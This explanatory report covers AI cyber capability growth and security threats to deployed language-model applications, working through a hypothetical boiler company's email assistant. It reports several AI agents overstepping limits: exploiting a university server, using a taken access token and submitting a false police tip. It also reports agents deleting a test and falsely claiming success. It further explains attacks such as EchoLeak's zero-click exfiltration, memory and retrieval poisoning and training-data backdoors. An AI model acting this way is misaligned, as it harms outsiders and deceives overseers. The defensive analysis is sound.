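### How quickly ability doubles

Evaluators often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would take. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour.

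In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) said it was unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

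A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, reached a similar conclusion. The firm worked with ten professional security experts and found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities had a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
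|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times. It describes the length of tasks, so a sixfold rise in a year doesn't mean that the danger to a company also grows sixfold. AISI limited each attempt in the tests behind its estimates to 2.5 million tokens, far below the 100 million it allowed on The Last Ones, so the estimates probably understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with the same model.

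All of these estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones will be harder to make because models are becoming too capable for the existing tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described evaluators redesigning their measurements in July. The Astra models beat the Zero Energy test the first time it was used on them, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Once a model passes every run, the completion rate can't show whether its successor is better, but time and cost still can. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's.

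### When these abilities become downloadable

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their leading models on their own servers, so they can monitor customers, block requests and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

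AISI estimated in July that the delay was four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, came out in June. On narrow tasks it matched models from February, but on cyber ranges it got only about as far as a model from the previous November. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February.

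In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, and Epoch's index of cyber ability. The delay for general AI abilities seems shorter, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May estimate of four months.

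If the delay holds, we can use it to estimate roughly when a model as capable as those that beat Zero Energy will be available to download. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

| Model to match | With Epoch's delay (6–7 months) | With AISI's delay (4–7 months) |
|---|---|---|
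| GPT-6 Astra | March to April 2027 | January to April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May to June 2027 | March to June 2027 |

One recent comparison suggests that the delay has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 was among the best closed models of June 2026, and the Chinese developer Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so no open-weight model has yet matched the Astra results.

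The dates could still be wrong by months. Open-weight developers might struggle to reproduce a large jump, or one of them might decide not to publish a very capable model. Even if the delay stays the same, the gap in ability depends on how fast the time horizon grows. A model that is 6.5 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's if the time horizon doubles every eight months, but only about 38% as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

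AISI tested Astra with safeguards off, so its results are a poor guide to the public version but a better guide to an open-weight model of the same ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison. AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier GLM-5.2.

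### Why ability does not translate directly into breaches

A company's expected number of breaches in a year is roughly the number of serious attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt gains a first foothold, multiplied by the chance that the intruder then reaches valuable data before anyone stops them. AISI's ranges measure something close to the last factor, but on a network that nobody is monitoring.

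Suppose the boiler company faces 100 serious attempts a year, 1% of them gain a foothold, and 10% of those footholds lead to a breach. It should expect 0.1 breaches a year, or one every ten years. If attackers get a model that raises that 10% to 90%, the expected number rises to 0.9 a year. If the company also adds a second login step that stops nine out of ten footholds, the number falls to 0.09, slightly below the original 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ninefold rise in one ability need not produce a ninefold rise in breaches.

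The number of attempts depends on what attackers want. A criminal who can already get in with stolen passwords, like the one GAO described, gains little from a model that can defeat a hardened network. Extortionists also have to get paid without being caught, which a cyber range doesn't test. But a skilled intruder's time used to be too expensive to spend on a small firm. At $168 a run, attacking the boiler company may become worthwhile, and the number of attempts would then rise as well.

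Safeguards make the best closed models harder to misuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try more than once, though OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Defenders can use the same models, often before attackers can. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI used AI to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform and fixed several real ones, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. Neither exercise shows how many breaches it prevented, but attackers can't exploit a vulnerability once it has been fixed.

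A security fix protects users only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. They worked from fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published but not yet shipped to users, and the published fixes showed where the flaws were. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The boiler company cannot make Mozilla ship updates faster, but it can install them on the day they arrive. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* summarised their concern as the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks.

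### What measurements add to forecasts

Range results come with definitions, unlike most of Gartner's predictions. AISI states what counts as success, how many attempts it made and which model it tested, so another evaluator could in principle repeat the work and disagree. The results also arrive sooner than breach statistics such as Verizon's, whose latest incidents happened before the jump AISI measured in April.

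These results also bear on the NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. On Zero Energy, the models completed every step after the initial access without human help. This doesn't settle the question, because the network had no active defenders and the models started with some access, but it leaves much less for a skilled human to do than the NCSC expected. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after the December results, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

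These measurements cannot be used to calculate the number of incidents. For example, applying AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months to Gartner's 9% of applications with frequent minor incidents would give an impossible figure of over 100% in less than a year and a half. Gartner's figure also mostly concerns faults in companies' own AI applications, whereas the ranges test attacks on ordinary networks. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of using advanced models in its own cyber defence, cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

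The measurements are more useful than a survey of last year's incidents for deciding when to act. The survey would give the boiler company little reason to hurry, but the open-weight delay suggests that the company should have its second login step and prompt updates in place by early 2027.

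## How do the main threats to a deployed language model work?

The networks in AISI's cyber ranges resemble those of any company, whether or not it uses AI. A company that runs a language model also has to protect the model, the text that goes into it and the tools it controls. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, describes ten such risks in the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In the boiler company's email assistant, problems can come from the input, components that other people made, the output, the powers the assistant has, or the cost of running it.

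An attack often passes through several of these places, so the company has several chances to stop it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary software that always gives the same result, such as one that rejects any refund above £50. A probabilistic control, such as a filter for suspicious emails, relies on a model and sometimes misses attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to use deterministic controls for every rule that can be expressed outside the model, and probabilistic ones to reduce the remaining risk.

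### Hostile input

If the boiler company put its assistant in a chat window on its website, a customer could type an instruction to ignore the refund limit. This is direct prompt injection. The further the assistant's permissions exceed the customer's, the more the customer can gain. If the assistant can see only that customer's orders, the customer learns nothing new by tricking it.

Jailbreaking overlaps with direct injection, but usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, for example by writing something abusive. A jailbroken reply would mostly embarrass the boiler company, while an injection could change what the software does.

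In an indirect injection, the attacker usually exploits permissions that someone else gave the assistant. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem. For example, an employee gives the assistant permission to read files and send messages, and an outsider's text then makes it use those permissions for the outsider's benefit.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. An outsider could have stolen company data by sending an employee a single email, without anyone clicking on anything. The email would contain text meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, and the model would treat the outsider's text as instructions. It would put confidential data into a web address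 in its answer, and the data would leave the company when the employee's software requested that address. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions and a filter to remove links, but the attack got around both.

Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install, but for about four months they used a product with a serious flaw that they didn't know about. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists exploitation as "none", based on a US government assessment from that June.

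Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, argued that the same theft is possible whenever a system has the combination Gartner warned against: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents it. The boiler company cannot remove the hostile text, because anyone can send it an email. It cannot remove the assistant's ability to send data out either, because the assistant's job is to reply, and the person who gets the reply may be the attacker. But it can limit the assistant's access to private data. If the software lets the assistant search only the sender's own orders, a hijacked assistant cannot give away anyone else's address. Attackers can forge a sender's email address, so the software should also send replies to the email address on file for that account.

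The researchers who found EchoLeak similarly argue that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises more general advice from OWASP, whose contributors rank prompt injection first among LLM risks. Like David C, OWASP expects some injections to succeed, so it advises developers to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. These limits contain the damage but don't prevent the injection, so a hijacked assistant can still do anything its permissions allow, such as granting £50 refunds to everyone whose email contains the injection.

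Most injections end with the conversation, but an assistant with a memory can carry one into later conversations. Suppose the boiler company's assistant saves notes about each customer and reads them before it replies. A hostile email might make it save a note that a manager has approved the sender for refunds. The attacker's later emails could look ordinary, because the assistant would find the approval in its own notes. If a bug mixes up customers' notes, the false note could also affect other customers.

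Developers usually keep each customer's notes separate and record where every note came from, so that staff can find and remove the bad ones after an incident. Filters that look for instructions are less useful against false notes, which can be worded as plain factual claims. It is more reliable to keep approvals in an ordinary database that the model can read but cannot change.

### Components from outside

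The boiler company probably did not train its own model. It may use a downloaded model, an adapter (a small file that adjusts a model for a particular job), open-source packages and MCP servers (programs that give the model access to tools and data). Someone who tampers with any of these can change the assistant's behaviour without sending it an email.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe several ways to attack a language model by tampering with its files. A model download can include code that runs as soon as the software loads it, so an attacker could control the server before the model generates any text. A malicious adapter can change how the model behaves without altering the original weights, so checking those weights would not reveal the problem. An attacker can also alter the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to change how the system processes dangerous text.

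An MCP server adds a written description of each of its tools to the model's context. The owner of a malicious server can therefore put an injection in a tool's description, and it will reach the model even if the assistant never uses that tool. Hostile text can also arrive in a tool's results, even from a server that isn't malicious, if the tool reads web pages or customer records that outsiders can edit.

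The standard protections come from ordinary software security. A company keeps a list of every component and checks that each file carries its publisher's digital signature. It also opens new models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code cannot reach other systems. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious file. If another company runs the MCP server, the boiler company may have no file to check, and the server's operator could change a tool after the boiler company approved it.

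A compromised component can reach many users at once. In 2025, attackers compromised Amazon Q, a programming assistant with more than 950,000 installs, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Cycode sells software security products, and its figure doesn't measure how many of the installed copies did any damage.

#### Poisoned training data

The boiler company might also train its model further on old customer emails and its clerks' replies. An attacker who can influence those examples can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a message contains a particular trigger. For example, a dishonest clerk could approve refunds whenever a customer mentioned a certain part number, and a model trained on those replies might learn to do the same.

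Developers can record where each example came from, compare the new model with the original on a fixed set of tests, and try likely triggers. But a model with a backdoor will pass any test that leaves out the trigger, and the trigger may be a topic or a style of writing, which is harder to guess than a word. The extra training can also weaken a model's refusals without any attacker, because it rewards the model for completing the task. The company should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even if it trusts all the data.

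#### Weaknesses in vector databases

The assistant finds relevant documents in a vector database, which software can search by meaning. The software splits each document into passages, and a model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When an email arrives, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps the top five.

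An attacker who can add a document to the store only has to get it into those five. If the boiler company stores incoming emails alongside its manuals, someone could send an email that closely matches a common question about warranties and gives a fraudster's phone number as the answer. The assistant might then give that number to other customers. A filter for injected instructions would miss the email because it contains only false information, with no instructions to detect.

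Suppliers often keep several companies' documents in one database. One company may then be able to infer information about another's documents even when the login system works properly, according to an article SC Media produced with OWASP. For example, the software might pick the five passages from everyone's documents that most closely match a user's query, then remove any the user is not allowed to see. If only three come back, the user knows that two close matches exist in documents they can't see.

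To prevent these problems, a developer can store only documents from approved sources, keep each company's data in a separate index, and apply access rules before the search. An approved document can still be wrong or out of date. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn that systems can lose track of a passage's source during the search. The model may then receive the official warranty terms and a customer's complaint about them as two similar pieces of text.

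### Unsafe output

An assistant can disclose sensitive data without any hostile input. Suppose the boiler company has two customers named J. Smith, and one of them asks when the engineer is coming. If the assistant searches by name, it might reply with the other customer's appointment and address. To avoid this, the software should identify which customer is asking and retrieve only that person's records.

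Access rules are less effective for assistants that work for employees. Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so in EchoLeak it was allowed to read the data it could have leaked. The rules could not distinguish the employee's request from an outsider's instructions.

A model can also reveal training data. Models are most likely to memorise text that is rare or appears many times, so a model trained on old emails might repeat a customer's bank details. Developers can remove personal data and duplicates before training, but filters miss some details, and strict filters also remove text the model needs.

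#### Hidden context

Users do not normally see the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the company's internal policies, but the model receives all of them as input and can repeat them. OWASP calls this hidden context exposure. The harm depends on what the text contains. It does little harm if a customer learns that the assistant has to be polite and sign as the service team, but a customer who learns the password for the order database may be able to get into it without using the assistant.

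According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that users could discover the hidden text. Developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it and never use it as the only way to enforce a rule. If the £50 refund limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who gets the model to ignore the prompt also removes the limit. A refund function that rejects larger amounts would still enforce it.

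Some useful instructions are sensitive. For example, an assistant may need to know which signs of fraud to look for, but a fraudster who learned them could use them to avoid detection. The company could move the fraud check into separate software, but simple rules may be worse than a model at recognising a suspicious story.

#### Passing generated text to other software

Developers have long treated user input as untrusted, and they need to treat a model's output the same way. If the assistant writes a database query and the software runs it unchecked, a successful prompt injection can delete records. If a clerk opens a draft reply in a web browser, code in the draft could run there.

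Displaying the text can leak data even if nobody clicks anything. Some programs automatically load images in a message by sending each image's full address to the server that hosts it, including any order details the model has put in that address. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list explicitly covers programs that fetch links automatically, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The GCVE record puts EchoLeak in the same general category, a failure to make output safe before another component uses it.

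Software can check that output follows a strict format, remove code from it and contact only approved web addresses. Model developers also build in some restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, when Claude uses the company's tool for reading web pages, it can open only addresses that the user provided or that appeared in earlier searches and pages. This prevents the model from simply adding a customer's details to an address and opening it.

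Anthropic warns that some risk remains. For example, a hostile page could offer hundreds of links, and its owner would learn something from which one the model chose. Anthropic suggests that developers worried about leaks consider turning the tool off. The boiler company would lose little by doing so, since its assistant rarely needs the web to answer questions about orders.

### Too much power

OWASP says a system has "excessive agency" when its powers let a bad output do damage. It gives three main causes. The system may have functions it doesn't need, such as deleting orders when its job is to look them up. It may have too much access, such as to every customer's records. Or it may act with too little supervision, such as paying refunds before anyone checks them.

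The remedies are to give the assistant fewer tools, make each tool do less, and restrict what each one can access. Checking tools one at a time isn't enough, because two tools that are reasonable on their own, such as "search orders" and "send email", can be unsafe when a model combines them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang regard unsafe combinations as a central research problem.

A person can approve important actions, but only if there aren't too many. A clerk who approves 300 replies a day at 20 seconds each spends 100 minutes on the work and barely has time to read each customer's email. The company would do better to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, so that the clerk has time to check them properly.

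#### False output that becomes a wrong action

OWASP's misinformation category includes false output that influences a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's next action. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the engineer is coming on Tuesday, the customer wastes a day. An agent that makes the same mistake may also cancel the real appointment on Thursday.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one example, an agent could not convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test and then reported that it had converted the tests. Some of the sessions came from staff at Transluce, the AI oversight lab where Zhang works, and the rest came from a public dataset. The rate could easily differ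 for other agents and other kinds of work.

OWASP recommends that developers base a model's answers on current, authoritative sources and have the model verify claims before it acts. Having ordinary software check the result is safer still. For example, after the assistant reports that it has booked an engineer, the software can look for the booking in the calendar. In some of Zhang's sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so software should also record approvals itself instead of relying on agents' reports.

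These checks work only when there is a record to check against. No database can confirm that a particular boiler is safe to switch back on, so the company should not let the assistant answer that question.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can harm outsiders even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had asked them to do.

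In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September. The tip never reached the police because it had gone into the website's spam.

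Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions can miss a harmful one, because its author has to think of them all in advance. A browser that blocked all forms except those on approved websites would have stopped the tip, no matter how the model interpreted its instructions.

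In other cases the models got past technical restrictions. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in software on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a credential that grants access to a system, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the fee.

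The models also filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website during Anthropic's tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This is hard to train away without making agents less useful, because companies want agents to try another approach when the first one fails. If the boiler company's assistant could not open an order, for example, it might find an administrator's password in an old document and use it to get in. Although it would be trying to help the customer, a program that reads strangers' emails would then have access to an account meant only for employees.

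Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police found the tip in the website's records, so the Philadelphia case has outside confirmation. Most of the other details come from Anthropic alone. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. The cases therefore show that this can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is in a customer's application.

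Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data. It considered them much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. Those earlier incidents arose in cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are more relevant to the boiler company because many began with ordinary tasks.

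Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also built a tool that blocked every case it had described, which is encouraging, but a tool built for known cases may miss new ones. Anthropic acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough to prevent this behaviour. The boiler company cannot disconnect its assistant from email, but it can give the assistant an account with very few permissions and keep passwords out of every file it can search.

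### Running up the bill

Most companies pay for a language model by the token, so attackers can run up a company's bill through the cost exhaustion attacks that Gartner forecasts. OWASP classes these attacks as "unbounded consumption", a category that also includes overloading a service until it stops working and copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries.

Agents are especially expensive to run because the software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the conversation starts with *C* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the model reads *nC* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so the cost rises quickly as tasks get longer.

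Suppose the boiler company's assistant starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each step adds 5,000. The model writes 500 tokens per step. The company pays £2 per million tokens the model reads and £10 per million it writes. An attacker sends 10,000 long, confusing emails for 0.1p each, or £10 in total. These figures are invented. Many providers charge less for text the software has already sent, which would reduce the bill.

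| | Limit of 20 steps | Limit of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads per email | 1,350,000 | 150,000 |
| Company's cost per email | £2.80 | £0.325 |
| Company's cost for 10,000 emails | £28,000 | £3,250 |
| Company's cost for each £1 the attacker spends | £2,800 | £325 |

Reducing the limit from 20 steps to 5 cuts the number of steps by 75% but the company's cost by 88%. However, the assistant would have to pass some genuine customers with complicated problems to a clerk.

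OWASP also recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given period. This stops a careless attacker, but a determined one can send each email from a different address, so the company also needs a limit on its total spending. If that limit is £100 a day and the assistant takes five steps per email, an attacker would use up the budget with about 308 emails, which cost 31p to send. The assistant would then stop answering anyone, so the company needs staff who can take over the inbox.

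Developers may have to set these limits themselves. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation in October 2025, the tool had no default limit on how many pages the model could fetch for one request. The same limits would also stop an agent that repeats an expensive step all night, which can happen because of a fault in the developer's own software.

### What OWASP's list for agents adds

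In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, users and technology companies. It covers systems that plan, make decisions and act over many steps. Six of its ten entries are mostly versions of threats that also affect simpler assistants.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest threat above |
|---|---|---|
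| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hostile input makes the agent pursue the attacker's aim | Prompt injection |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone misuses the agent's accounts or access rights | Excessive agency |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a compromised tool, server or other agent | Compromised components |
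| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text from the agent runs as code | Unsafe output handling |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile text stays in what the agent reads | Injection that persists in memory |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | – |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | False output |
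| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | False output |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised agent acts against its original purpose | Excessive agency |

The main additions concern groups of agents and the people who supervise them. Suppose the boiler company used one agent to read emails, another to check stock and a third to order parts. If the first agent misread "2 valves" as "20 valves", the others might treat the number as correct and order 20. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) calls this kind of spread a cascading failure. A chain of five agents that each handle 98% of cases correctly would get only about 90% right, if their errors are independent and none of them catches another's mistakes.

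Human-agent trust exploitation can weaken the usual safeguard of having a person approve important actions. A clerk approving a refund may rely on the agent's explanation of why it is justified, and a model can write a persuasive explanation for a bad decision. The clerk should therefore see the original email and the order record as well as the agent's summary.

OWASP also introduced the principle of least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. Least agency goes further than the older principle of least privilege, which restricts what a program can reach. The boiler company might apply least privilege by limiting its assistant to refunds of £50, but to apply least agency it would also ask whether the assistant should pay any refund without a clerk's approval.

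The evidence behind the list is harder to judge. Cycode says it is based on real incidents from 2025 rather than projections, but its first example, EchoLeak, had no known victims. The list is also convenient for vendors. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* links the company's own security product to five of the ten entries. Buyers can learn which threats the product is meant to address, but not how often it stops them.

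The entries about communication between agents matter little to a company until it has more than one assistant. The entry on rogue agents is more relevant than its wording suggests, because Tenable describes such agents as compromised, yet nobody had compromised Claude when it sent the false tip to the police. A company that looked only for signs of an intruder would probably have missed what Claude did.

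## Which threats rank highest, and do incident records agree?

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten risks by importance. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also counted incident records, and the count and the vote differed widely on two of the ten risks.

### How OWASP made the ranking

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes everything for free. No law requires anyone to follow its lists, but Respan, which sells tools for testing AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. The boiler company might first see the ranking in a large customer's security questionnaire.

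Hundreds of practitioners contributed their judgement. The project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, which sorted 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, or 14%, had too little detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the ranking.

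The vote counts for 75% of the result and the incident data for 25%. The project's leaders kept the data's share low so that one noisy year would not override the practitioners. They wanted the data to move an entry by about a tier, and no further, when the two sources strongly disagreed.

Some of the people and companies involved in the list sell security products, and a vendor with a filter for prompt injections benefits when that threat stays at the top. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems ...*, advises people to read Wilson's commentary on the list with both roles in mind. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) welcomed two sponsors that sell products for securing AI, F5 and WitnessAI.

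### The ten risks in order

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 | Up 2 |
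| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | – | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | Down 5 |

Some of these entries had other names and narrower definitions in earlier editions. Unbounded consumption, for example, was "model denial of service" in 2023.

Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb and Infosecurity Magazine puts it first among the fastest-growing threats. Unbounded consumption partly regained places it had lost since 2023, while excessive agency has risen in both new editions.

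Three entries rose past others and improper output handling dropped to the bottom, while the other six (prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, poisoning, hidden context and vector weaknesses) kept their order relative to each other. Respan writes that almost everything moved, and eight of the ten entries do have a new number, but supply chain and poisoning each fell one place only because excessive agency overtook them.

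A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling fell in 2026 even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. OWASP's codes follow the ranking, so "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption. A security report that cites a code should therefore also give the year.

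The vote and the incident records agree about excessive agency, so its third place is one of the better-supported results. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that AI systems need more agency because a tightly limited system cannot find and repair its own security gaps. His argument may suit a system whose job is to repair software, but it is a poor reason to let the boiler company's email assistant search every order, since a separate tool could do the repairs with its own permissions.

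### What a weight of 25% can do

OWASP probably did not combine the two sources by taking a weighted average of each entry's ranks. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would rank eleventh or lower on incidents alone, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. The two sources agree on sensitive information disclosure, and if it came second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place.

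OWASP more likely combined scores, so a large lead in the vote would have counted for more than a narrow one. The scores below, out of 100, are invented to show how this could work.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined, 75% vote | Combined, 50% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Excessive agency | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
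| Misinformation | 30 | 80 | 42.5 | 55 |
| Hidden context exposure | 40 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Misinformation would come last of these five on the vote alone. With the incident data included, it ranks above hidden context exposure but still well below the top three. Prompt injection narrowly keeps first place. With these numbers, it would lose first place if the vote's weight were below about 72%, and it would come fourth if the two sources were weighted equally. The real scores may be less sensitive to the weights, but any ranking that combines two sources that disagree this much depends partly on how much its makers trust each one.

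### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the low number is not a reason to weaken those defenses.

This is probably partly true. Simple injected commands rarely worked against most of the models Ye and colleagues tested. Researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it before any attacker had used it, as far as the company knows.

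But the explanation fits badly with other entries on the list. Companies have also spent heavily on preventing data leaks, and for much longer than they have worried about prompt injection, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the incident records. If heavy spending on defence removes a threat from the public record, sensitive information disclosure should rank lower too.

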